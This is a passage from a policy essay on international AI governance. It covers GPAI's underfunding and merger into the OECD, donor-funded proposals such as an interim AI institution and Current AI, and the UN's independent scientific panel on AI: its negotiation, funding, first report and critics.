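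This arrangement made it harder to raise money. Brookings points out that governments find it nearly impossible to fund another government's research centre. They can pay an international organisation more easily, but not all the founders had foreseen that the partnership would need such payments. To attract members, its promoters had let governments expect that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind (staff time or services instead of cash). The partnership could not plan on such a budget, staff left often, and it lost its early momentum.

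The founders also described the mission in ambiguous terms. The 2018 plan was for a single source of policy analysis that would "guide AI policy development and the responsible adoption of AI". In their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the fifteen founders kept "guide" but dropped "policy" from the phrase, describing an initiative "to guide the responsible development and use of AI".

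Many experts joined GPAI believing they would recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries had insisted from the start that governments would make policy themselves, in places such as the OECD and the European Commission. They wanted GPAI to produce practical tools for carrying out that policy. The experts grew frustrated and, in Brookings' judgement, produced little that was useful. The OECD had its own network of experts, who helped it write a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a method for tracking incidents. That network attracted people who wanted results.

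Still, the vague mission probably helped to get GPAI founded. In 2019 France described a body with a long-term role in proposing guidelines, which was roughly what the United States did not want. A precise mandate in 2020 would have forced one of them to give way, and the United States had already shown that it could stay out. The vagueness about money is harder to defend. It made recruitment easier, but no major government had threatened to stay away over the cost, and the sums were small.

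Brookings' account favours the OECD. It credits the OECD with filling the gap that GPAI left, predicts that the merger will cure all three faults, and advises the United Nations to reuse an existing body instead of building one. Someone who had worked at the Montreal or Paris centre might say that GPAI was an independent body whose members never funded it properly during those four years.

### The merger

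GPAI's own papers support much of this history. Its secretariat described the route to the merger in a concept note for members (GPAI, 2024). An agreement between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting the secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Members spent that year trying to negotiate a replacement and failed, so they extended the old agreement by six months, to 30 June 2024.

A working group that began with 18 members met five times between January and May. In March it proposed that GPAI either keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's AI work and keep its name. GPAI's executive council chose the merger at the same meeting, but settling the details took until June. The council approved a draft on 4 June on condition that the secretariat clarify the role of the centres, which suggests that the centres had defenders. One member's request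 also led to new wording on equal treatment and control of the budget.

The council approved the final version on 26 June, when the hosting agreement had four days left. It gave ministers two days to comment, and if none did, the text would count as approved.

Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi in July, in a declaration that repeated the promise they had made at their previous summit there to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity" (GPAI, 2024). The members had thus decided who would control and fund the partnership four years after they founded it, when they faced a deadline and had few options left.

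The concept note answers the questions from 2020 quite precisely. A plenary of all members now approves the work programme and decides by consensus. The centres, which by then included one in Tokyo, attend the plenary as observers and have seats on a steering group that prepares decisions but does not take them. Their governments still pay for them. They need the plenary's approval to publish anything under the GPAI name. For other projects they can use an affiliated brand with a different logo, once members have had three weeks to comment. Experts contribute to the work and governments sign it off, which settles the old argument about who makes policy in the governments' favour.

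Most of the money comes from the OECD's regular budget. Members outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year, whereas GPAI's members had been contributing €54,000 each towards the secretariat. The lower fee makes it easier to join, but it also means these countries now contribute little of the total. The eight such members in 2026 would together pay €160,000. The note promises them an equal footing in everything, including the chance for their citizens to work in the secretariat, but the partnership's budget is part of the OECD's, which the OECD's own members adopt.

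### What the merged body has done since

The merged body began with 44 member countries, according to the OECD (2024). It now has 46 and the European Union, with more than 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Malta and Saudi Arabia were the newest members in February 2026. Applicants have to show a proactive role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights", but the members seem to have applied this condition loosely to Saudi Arabia.

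Its most distinctive project is probably the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The OECD opened the framework in February 2025. Companies describe how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their reports so that outsiders can compare them. A second version of the framework followed, and OECD staff have begun to analyse the submissions in *Inside AI risk management* and *Governing agentic AI*, the second of which covers systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

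Ministers met in New Delhi again on 20 February 2026, and Singapore and Korea chaired the meeting. The chairs' summary, GPAI (2026), lists plans for live data on computing capacity and AI investment, a toolkit for governments writing AI policies, more open-source tools for the OECD's catalogue, and a study of AI in agriculture. The three centres reported on pilot projects and their work with young people.

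This is steady work, and more of it than Brookings found in GPAI's first four years. It is difficult to judge how much is due to GPAI, because the OECD was already tracking incidents and collecting tools before the merger and would presumably have continued. The partnership clearly did give countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, a formal say in the programme.

### What a new body costs

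Brookings concludes from GPAI's experience that anyone planning an international body should budget at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, or $25 million to $35 million in total. It gives no breakdown, so the figure is best read as an experienced observer's rule of thumb.

GPAI's secretariat had much less. If all 29 members had paid the €54,000, it would have received about €1.6 million a year, roughly a third of the lower figure. (The centres had national funding on top of this, so the partnership as a whole spent more.)

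The five-year guarantee may matter as much as the amount. A body that has to ask for money every year cannot offer people secure jobs, and GPAI kept losing its staff. But governments find a guarantee hardest to give. Brookings notes that they would have to fight over taking the money from another programme, or accept it from rich countries or technology companies that attach conditions. Founders can have that argument before the launch by writing funding rules into the founding agreement, as the founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization did.

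### Paying for a body before governments agree

Harris and Deb would avoid the fight by not asking governments for the money. Harris teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and once managed research at Meta. Deb was then a managing director at the Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation. They start from the view that AI develops faster than governments can regulate it. UN officials had told them by email that a small team would grow into a full UN AI office by the end of 2025, which Harris and Deb considered far too slow.

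Harris and Deb propose that one or more philanthropists give "tens of millions of dollars" to run an Interim International AI Institution for three years. It would employ 50 to 60 experts full time in one place. Its first task would be to provide lawyers, engineers, translators and advice on legislative strategy to any legislature or regulator writing AI rules. Harris and Deb say they have seen legislators in California, where much of the industry is based, struggle without such help.

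The institution would also design a licensing and registration system for AI models before any law required one, so that the first country to make licensing compulsory would have a tested system to adopt. It would develop ways to monitor harm, such as searching the dark web for systems that generate child abuse images. Its staff would try to bring rival standards together, such as the labelling schemes for AI-generated content that an Adobe-led coalition and China were developing separately. They would also coordinate research in fields such as climate and health, and arrange for academics to use computing power that companies set aside.

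The last task is to prepare for the institution's replacement. Staff would record what worked and what failed, follow UN working practices where possible, and advise on what should come next. After three years, or sooner, the donors could hand the institution and its assets to the UN.

The budget seems realistic. A gift of $30 million would allow about $167,000 a year for each of sixty people over three years, including travel and meetings. Brookings' estimate is $15 million to $21 million over the same period, near the bottom of the range that Harris and Deb have in mind. They expect philanthropists to find the money easily, though their own rough count makes this less certain. They estimate that US foundations gave a little over $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. A gift of $30 million would equal almost a third of what these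 foundations gave to AI governance and policy in those six years.

### Who would the interim institution answer to?

The proposal has a legitimacy problem because the institution would draft rules for governments and coach legislators on how to pass them, though no government would have asked for it. Harris and Deb accept that it could not last without a democratic mandate, which is why they put "interim" in the name. They could add that its licensing system would bind nobody until a legislature adopted it.

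That is true, but whoever writes the first workable version has considerable influence over the final one. CERN's provisional organisation also designed its successor, but governments funded it and sat on its council. Here, governments would join after three years, when the staff had already been hired and the systems built. They should worry about Johnson's finding that states tend to have weaker control over bodies that international staff helped to design.

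Donor influence is a related difficulty. Harris and Deb write that "Philanthropic wealth is never apolitical" and that the institution would need checks on its funders. They would have civil society groups advise the donors, and they recommend studying how the UN handled Ted Turner's gift. Turner, a media owner, promised $1 billion to UN causes in 1997 and created the United Nations Foundation to channel it. UN officials supervise how the UN uses the money through a joint committee with the foundation and through an office whose advisory board the Deputy Secretary-General chairs.

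Turner gave to an organisation that already had members, rules and officials who could turn down a project. The interim institution would have none of these until the handover, and for those three years its donors would choose its leaders and priorities. An independent board with fixed terms, and money paid in full at the start, would reduce the risk of donor control. Harris and Deb leave such details open, much as GPAI's founders did.

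They also mention the Gates Foundation, which gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018–2019, more than any donor except the United States. They cite this as proof of how much a philanthropist can add to an international body, but it is equally good evidence that such a body can come to depend on one.

The handover would need the approval of the UN's leadership, as the proposal acknowledges. Because the obvious donors are American, member states might see the institution as an American project and refuse it. It would then have to find new money or close. Deb worked for the kind of organisation that the proposal asks for funding, so he has practical knowledge of donors and perhaps a generous view of them.

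Their claim that no intergovernmental body then played a role in AI governance is wrong, because the OECD had played one since at least 2019. They could also have learned from GPAI's four years, since it too began work first and left hard questions for later.

### Current AI: the money came first

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, a group of donors announced a $400 million investment in Current AI, a new international AI organisation (Current AI, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership*, 2025). The money was to come from the French government, other governments, foundations, and companies including Google and Salesforce. One of the main backers was the AI Collaborative, which Fortune (2025) describes as part of the Omidyar Network, Deb's employer.

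Current AI differs from the institution that Harris and Deb had proposed. It funds and builds AI for public use, such as open datasets and software, and one of its organisers said at the launch that it would not work on policy or regulation, according to All Global News' *Google AI Partnership Launches with $400M+ Funding*. It therefore never needed a mandate from states. But it shows how quickly an organisation can start when money is not the obstacle.

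Current AI's money has come in slowly so far. Fortune called the $400 million an initial endowment, which normally means money that an organisation already holds, but by July 2026 the usual word was "commitments". Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reported that France had contributed €100 million, that total commitments were above $400 million, and that the organisation had only just started spending. The goal is $2.5 billion over five years. At an even pace, donors would have committed about $700 million in the seventeen months after the launch, but the total had hardly moved.

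The spending Current AI has announced is small by comparison. In June 2026 it promised $3.2 million, less than 1 per cent of the commitments, in pilot grants for cultural projects in sub-Saharan Africa, the Arab region and the Brazilian Amazon. In July it published a survey of open-source AI that covers 421 products in detail (Willison, 2026, *Open Source AI Gap Map*). Current AI could work fast once it had people in place. It built a chatbot in seven weeks on Apertus, an open Swiss language model, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*.

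Five months after the launch, Current AI (2025) was still advertising for its first chief executive. The job went to Ayah Bdeir, who had run AI strategy at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Martin Tisné, the founder, chairs the organisation and is also chief executive of the AI Collaborative, one of its largest funders. This overlap is common enough in philanthropy and may do no harm in an organisation that gives grants for datasets. It would be a serious problem in one that drafted licensing rules for AI companies, with Google among its donors.

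Current AI can take seventeen months before it spends much because it has years of funding ahead of it. The same delay would use up almost half the planned life of the interim institution, with its three-year budget and its promise to act faster than governments.

France's €100 million would cover even the upper end of Brookings' estimate for about fifteen years. France was also one of the two governments that led GPAI, so the partnership's founders could have afforded to give it more. It was probably short of funds because they had told everyone it would cost very little.

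## How did the United Nations get from an advisory report to a working panel?

The United Nations took almost the opposite route from Current AI, whose donors announced the money first. An advisory group consulted for most of a year, world leaders agreed to create a scientific panel on AI, and diplomats spent eight months deciding how it would work. UN officials looked for money last. The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

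### The Advisory Body

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, first proposed an advisory group on AI in 2020, as part of a plan for digital cooperation. The group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, started work on 26 October 2023 for a twelve-month term. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations. The call for experts had drawn more than 1,800 nominees, according to the body's timeline.

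The members met in New York on 7 and 8 December and published an interim report that month. It described what international AI governance should do, such as tracking the technology and making national rules compatible, but left the choice of institutions for later. Participants in the consultation that followed could therefore respond to a written text.

According to a United Nations press release, the consultation involved more than 2,000 participants, over 50 meetings around the world and 18 detailed discussions with experts, each on a single issue. The Advisory Body also reviewed more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals.

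*Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, came out in September 2024. Its seven proposals were a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue among governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training and capacity building, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

They also discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend one. They thought states might have to consider an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks of AI became more serious and concentrated. For the moment, they preferred what the United Nations calls "light institutional mechanisms". The United Nations could therefore found a panel quickly, because a panel, unlike an inspectorate, needed only a resolution.

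### What leaders agreed in the Global Digital Compact

Heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024. The compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a General Assembly resolution on international cooperation, so no parliament had to ratify it.

Two of the Advisory Body's seven proposals became firm decisions. The Assembly would establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the technology's impacts, risks and opportunities, and would start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders". Leaders were less definite about the rest. For example, they asked Guterres for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity building but did not create the proposed fund. The closest equivalent to the proposed AI office is the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which grew out of the office of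 Guterres's technology envoy in January 2025 and covers AI among other subjects.

The Advisory Body recommended creating the panel, as Guterres later told the panel in remarks the UN published as *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. But governments may not have got the idea from the body's final report, which appeared in the same month as the compact. Diplomats must have negotiated most of the compact without it, though they did have the interim report, and many probably followed the consultation.

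The compact left almost all of the panel's design open, including how many experts it would have, who would choose them and who would pay. With IPBES, the biodiversity panel, governments had negotiated the functions before agreeing to create it. Agreeing to create the AI panel first is probably one reason it took less time. The Assembly founded it 22 months after the Advisory Body started work, while IPBES took more than seven years from the first proposal to its founding. The disagreements about the AI panel's design emerged later, in 2025.

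### Eight months of drafts

The compact called for negotiations on the mandates and working arrangements of the panel and the dialogue, which the UN calls their "terms of reference and modalities". The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, co-facilitated the negotiations.

They met member states on 17 January and 19 February 2025 and other groups on 18 February. An online form for written submissions was open from 1 to 21 February. The United Nations' official calendar, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, lists twelve meetings with member states between January and June and only two with outside groups, the second of which was an information session.

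On 28 February the co-facilitators published the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). They presented it as a summary of what they had heard and warned that its wording would not necessarily appear in the draft. It describes quite an ambitious panel, which would watch for new developments, give early warnings and start its own research on gaps in countries' capacity. A selection committee would oversee the choice of experts.

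The zero draft followed on 19 March. States went through it in five readings before the first revision on 15 May, and further revisions came on 4 June, 24 June and 17 July. The texts differ most on these four points:

| Text (2025) | Who chooses the experts | "Plenary on AI" | Follow-up text on AI governance | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20; Assembly elects 40 advisers | No | None, only a summary by the dialogue's co-chairs | No exclusion in the numbered paragraphs |
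| First revision, 15 May | A 20-member appointment committee picks 40 | Yes | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt | None in CADE's summary |
| Second revision, 4 June | Secretary-General proposes a closed list of 40; Assembly appoints | No | A chapter in the compact's 2027 review | Preamble describes the compact as non-military |
| Third revision, 24 June | As before, but list not "closed"; at most two per nationality | No | An Assembly resolution before the review | Resolution excludes military AI |
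| Fourth revision, 17 July | As before, but at most two per affiliation | No | A negotiated declaration | Exclusion also covers the panel's and dialogue's activities |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | As before, but at most two per nationality or affiliation | No | Consultations on "common understandings" | Same as the fourth revision |

#### Choosing the members

In the zero draft, the Secretary-General's twenty experts would have run the panel. The Assembly's forty advisers, with seats divided equally among the UN's regional groups, would only have contributed to the experts' work. The first revision merged the two groups into one panel of forty, chosen by an independent committee. States would elect ten of the committee's members, and the Secretary-General would appoint ten.

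The co-facilitators dropped that committee in the second revision, published as the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*. Under the new procedure, the Secretary-General would issue an open call and propose forty names for the Assembly to appoint. The final resolution kept this procedure, though states adjusted the details along the way. Under the second and third revisions, the Secretary-General was to give due consideration to candidates nominated by governments. The fourth revision omitted this wording, but the final resolution restored it.

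#### The Plenary on AI

The Plenary on AI was part of the draft resolution for twenty days. CADE, a project that helps civil society groups follow digital diplomacy, describes the plenary as it appeared in the first revision in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The plenary would have been a subsidiary of the General Assembly, meeting twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give input. It would also have elected half of the appointment committee and set the date and place of the next dialogue.

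Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the underlying dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The developing countries wanted governments to have a light administrative link to the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence the panel. Oweke does not mention the plenary by name, but it fits what his bloc was asking for, and its removal fits what the richer countries wanted. He was a party to the dispute, and a European negotiator might describe the proposed link as more of a threat to the panel's independence.

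The second revision instead gave the Assembly an annual conversation with the panel, and the final resolution allows up to two a year. Governments can comment there but decide nothing. This protects the experts, but Oweke points out that the resolution does not say how the panel should get rules on conflicts of interest, how experts write reports and who approves them. At the IPCC and IPBES, plenaries of member states set these rules. Oweke thinks governments could not agree on detailed principles and accepted a vague text because it was expedient.

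#### A follow-up text

The dispute over a follow-up text was about whether the dialogue would lead to anything that governments had to negotiate. The co-facilitators proposed a declaration in May, a chapter in the review of the compact in early June, and a full Assembly resolution on AI governance three weeks later. They had returned to a declaration by July and reduced it to consultations in August. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) calls the proposed resolution a contentious point in the talks.

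Under the final version, the co-chairs of the second dialogue in 2027 will consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". The result will feed into the review of the compact and "further discussions", but no government has promised to adopt anything.

#### Military AI

Successive drafts widened the exclusion of military AI. The second revision only described the compact as covering the non-military domain. In the third, the exclusion applied to the resolution itself, and from the fourth onward it also applied to the work of the panel and the dialogue.

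Guterres seems to have overlooked the last change. At a press conference in February 2026, a reporter asked what the panel would do about AI in war zones such as Gaza. According to the United Nations transcript, he replied that weaponisation was a major concern and that he hoped the panel would clarify "what exactly is happening", which the resolution does not allow it to do.

#### Adoption

In a letter to delegations on 4 June, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) planned only one more meeting, on 11 June, and a silence procedure "shortly thereafter". But two more public revisions followed. The Assembly's president then circulated a fifth revision, dated 1 August, with the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025).

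The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote on 26 August. According to the United Nations record, the United States did not ask for a vote, though it cast the only vote against another text at the same meeting. Six months later, the United States took a different view of the panel.

### Two submissions, checked against the drafts

Several organisations sent the co-facilitators comments on the zero draft, although the form for written input had closed a month before the draft appeared. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses worldwide, commented on it paragraph by paragraph. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, proposed a different structure for the panel.

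Later drafts match three of the requests in the business submission, ICC (2025). The ICC wanted the panel to summarise existing knowledge and do no new research, and the first revision gave the panel the task of "synthesising and analysing existing research". The ICC also questioned a phrase about identifying "model biases" and proposed deleting it, and the phrase was gone by the second revision. Finally, it objected to calling the dialogue "an intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform", because this might suggest separate meetings for governments and everyone else. It asked for the compact's own wording, "governments and all relevant stakeholders", and a draft in May used very similar wording.

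The ICC's other requests were less successful. The final resolution does not mention intellectual property, which the ICC raised twice, or the OECD, whose work it wanted the panel to use. The ICC had praised the expert committee of twenty as small and agile, but the panel ended up with forty members. The ICC also asked whether the dialogue would complement or replace the AI summits, but no draft dealt with that.

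The main proposal in the Oxford paper of 28 April, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), was a council of forty member states. The Assembly would elect them for three years, and the council would approve both the experts and the annual report. Any state could record its dissent in a footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority. Morse and colleagues hoped governments would take the findings more seriously if they had approved them. They expected a two-thirds rule to be faster than the consensus the IPCC requires.

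No later draft contained such a council. The Plenary on AI, which appeared 17 days after the paper, also let states help choose experts, but it had no power over reports and did not last. Under the Oxford procedure, the Secretary-General's office would put together a slate of candidates for states to approve. The panel got its members in roughly this way, except that the whole Assembly approved them.

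The resolution omits most of the Oxford paper's other ideas. Morse and colleagues wanted four permanent working groups, on capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and development goals, but the resolution lets the panel decide on working groups. They also wanted to exclude anyone employed by industry or government from the expert committee, while the ICC wanted company scientists on the panel. The negotiators allowed company employees to serve but required candidates to declare their interests.

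A match between a submission and a later draft does not prove that the submission influenced the draft. The co-facilitators wrote in their June letter that they had based the second revision on member states' edits and their own compromise proposals. A diplomat may have taken an edit from a submission, but the drafts would not show it. Other groups also asked for the same things. The CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, wanted the panel to build on existing research. The February elements paper, which came before both submissions, already had the panel drawing on existing initiatives and research networks. The phrase about governments and all relevant stakeholders came from the compact, which every government had accepted.

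The deletion of "model biases" is perhaps the change most likely to have resulted from outside influence, because it followed a specific request about a phrase that was new in the zero draft. But a government could have objected to it independently.

### Forty experts and two votes against

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Staff from the UN's digital office, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO reviewed the applications, and Guterres sent the Assembly forty names in February 2026.

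The list has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most the resolution allows. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, and so doubts whether the panel can be kept free of the industry's influence.

The Assembly appointed all forty experts on 12 February, by 117 votes to 2. According to the United Nations record, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. More than seventy of the 193 member states did not vote. The United States had asked for the vote, and its delegate called the panel an "overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). Ukraine supported the panel but was worried about a conflict of interest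 involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. Because the Assembly voted on the forty names together, Ukraine could not object to one without withholding its support from the rest.

The American objection came too late to stop the panel, which already existed under a resolution that the United States had let through in August. Filling its seats took only a simple majority, and the two Americans were appointed despite the objection. The objection could still affect the panel's funding and its access to American companies, which build many of the systems it assesses.

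Members serve until February 2029. They held their first meeting online on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

### Who pays, and who staffs it

The resolution gives the panel no budget. It directs the Secretary-General to arrange staff support "within existing resources and mandates" and encourages governments, companies, foundations and others to make voluntary contributions. This arrangement was probably meant in part to keep the draft away from the Assembly's budget committee.

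The UN was short of funds. At the February press conference, a South African journalist reminded Guterres that the UN expected to run out of money in July and asked how it would support the panel. Guterres answered that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" and that member states should pay their dues.

The panel's first report lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, as donors. The fund belongs to the philanthropic group that employed Deb, who had proposed in 2024 that donors pay for an interim AI institution. The secretariat thanks the donors, "without whom the Panel would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities", for money and help in kind. By its own account, then, existing resources were not enough. Spain had also co-led the negotiations, and it hosted the panel's first in-person meeting.

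The resolution calls for voluntary contributions to be made public. Contributors' names are public, but the report gives no amounts, so readers cannot compare the panel's income with what Brookings recommends for a new body. The funding looks short-term, since Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings when he briefed the Assembly in June.

Staffing did not go quite as governments had planned. Oweke writes that they distrusted UN agencies, which compete for mandates and donors, and wanted them to provide only administrative help. They were also unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's digital office alone, so the resolution refers to a working group of all the agencies dealing with AI. In practice, the head of the digital office, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat. Nine of the 21 staff listed in the report are from that office, including two who handle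 fundraising and logistics.

The way the drafting staff work gives the experts some protection. Three people from the United Nations University helped edit the report, and on its content they answered to the panel, not to the digital office. According to the FAQ, the panel's findings also do not need UN review or approval.

### Writing the first report

The resolution calls for an annual report to be presented at the dialogue. The first dialogue was due in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, so the panel had about four months from its first meeting to prepare the report. The co-chairs decided that a full assessment was impossible and aimed for a preliminary one, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

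Bengio described the method to the Assembly on 19 June, in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*. The panel formed seven working groups: AI science; uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; personal wellbeing and child safety; and management and governance. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join. Each group had a volunteer to keep it on schedule, and every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings.

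In April, members met for three days in Madrid, where they settled the structure of the report and set up a small editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. They did the rest of the work online, in more than sixty meetings. Ressa told reporters that members wrote the text in about a month and a half and that its figures only covered the period up to May.

Similar bodies take far longer. Oweke puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years and IPBES's at three. Much of that time goes on reviews by governments and outside scientists. The AI panel had no time for an outside review. Its members describe the preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, so this consultation comes after the first report.

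In the report, the panel finds that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. It finds no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act, but it may arrive too late. The panel calls the institutions that could assess AI systems independently "embryonic".

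The report makes no recommendations, because the Assembly asked for work that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. Some governments seem not to have realised this. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc at the June briefing, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". At the launch on 1 July, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. The question was topical because the American government had just made Anthropic withdraw two models for 18 days.

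Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to present evidence. Ressa said that the prescribing would happen in Geneva, "where the states sit at the table", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. Bengio's reason is a good one, but Ressa overstated what the Geneva dialogue could deliver, since its only required product in 2026 was a summary by its co-chairs. Neither the panel nor the dialogue was therefore an obvious place to take up the question of an international testing body.

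### Criticism of the report

The sharpest early criticism concerned the panel's independence. It came a week after the launch, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had been a member of the Advisory Body that proposed the panel. The researchers accept that there is no evidence that donors or companies have captured the panel, but they object that outsiders cannot check. The panel's report leaves out how much each donor gave and on what conditions, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, has a searchable database of its experts' declarations.

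They have a strong case on money and interests. The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated, but it does not require anyone to publish those disclosures.

Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments can filter the panel's findings, as they do when they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. It seems they cannot. The Assembly heard a briefing twelve days before publication but had no power to change the text, and the plenary that might have gained that power had been dropped from the draft a year earlier.

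Their third complaint is that the report hides disagreement. At the June briefing, the Assembly's president had encouraged the co-chairs to be "as candid as possible", and the panel describes its task as documenting both consensus and disagreement. But the published text presents a "broad consensus" and notes that members need not endorse every point, so outsiders cannot tell which findings the members argued about. The panel took the disclaimer about endorsement almost word for word from the Advisory Body's final report, including the odd phrase that agreement is broad "but not unilateral".

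Ressa gave a partial answer when she told governments that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Forty people who must agree tend to keep what all of them can accept, so the alarming findings needed broad agreement to be included. This fairly describes how consensus works, but it also confirms that the report left out stronger or dissenting views. Publishing those views with the reasons for each side would have been more useful to a government trying to judge the uncertain risks.

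Five of the report's eight headline findings are about unequal access and influence, the conditions countries need to benefit from AI, damage to public information, and human rights. This makes the researchers' claim that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of existing harms less convincing. They are right, though, that the panel does not explain how it chose its priorities. They also point out that the panel relies on developers' own test results while warning that developers should not assess themselves.

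Eryk Salvaggio also objected to the panel's definition of AI. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), he argues that it leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that governments will copy the omission into their policies. The definition does describe machines that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning anyone who builds them. But Salvaggio acknowledges that the report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, so the effect on policy may be smaller than he fears.

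Governments were more supportive. At the June briefing, the EU offered its support and suggested topics for shorter briefs between annual reports, including AI's effects on children and jobs. It also asked how the panel manages conflicts of interest when many members have ties to technology companies or national institutes.

The panel's first full annual report is due at the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The Assembly can then reconsider the mandates of the panel and the dialogue when it reviews the compact, more than a year before the forty experts' terms end.

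## Who is heard in consultations, and do they change the result?

The scientific panel's companion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its organisers had spent the first half of the year asking outsiders what it should discuss and what would make it a success.

Organisers usually give two reasons for consulting. Outsiders may know things that drafters don't, such as how a rule would work in a country with few software engineers. People may also accept a decision more readily if they had a say in it, even when it goes against them.

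### What would count as evidence?

To show that a consultation better informed the drafters, one would need to find a fact or argument that was new to them and a change it led to in the text. This requires the submissions, the successive drafts and the drafters' reasons. American regulators have to provide all three. They publish a proposed rule, collect comments and answer the significant ones, and a court can strike down the rule if they don't. International organisations, by contrast, seldom give their reasons.

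Acceptance is harder to test. Testing it means comparing people who had a say with similar people who did not, preferably on a decision that both groups dislike. Attendance figures don't help, because people who already trust a process are more likely to attend.

Political scientists have studied both questions, mostly outside AI. Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (*The Opening Up of International Organizations*, 2013) coded the access rules of 298 bodies in 50 international organisations from 1950 to 2010 and found that outside groups gained far more access over that period. To learn what makes such groups effective, Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (*NGO Influence in International Organizations*, 2018) surveyed more than 400 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) active in five international organisations and interviewed officials. Their explanation is that officials give groups access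 in exchange for useful information, and the groups gain influence. The groups rated their own influence, though, so they may have overstated it.

In *Does Stakeholder Involvement Foster Democratic Legitimacy in International Organizations?*, Agné, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2015) surveyed organisations with different degrees of involvement in international bodies. Greater involvement did not lead organisations to see these bodies as more democratically legitimate, perhaps because close contact shows a group how little its opinion counts. The wider public may react differently. In survey experiments about climate negotiations, Bernauer and Gampfer (2013) found that people thought better of the talks when civil society took part.

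### Preparing the Geneva Dialogue

The president of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, to chair the first Dialogue. They consulted online, in person and through regional meetings. Preparation lasted eight months according to the UN's FAQ on the Dialogue, but six months from January 2026 according to a UN announcement carried by IT-Online, a South African news site.

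In January, at the start of the process, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) recommended regional consultations, open submissions and targets for a balanced mix of participants. It warned against "two days of scripted national statements". The co-chairs followed at least the first two recommendations.

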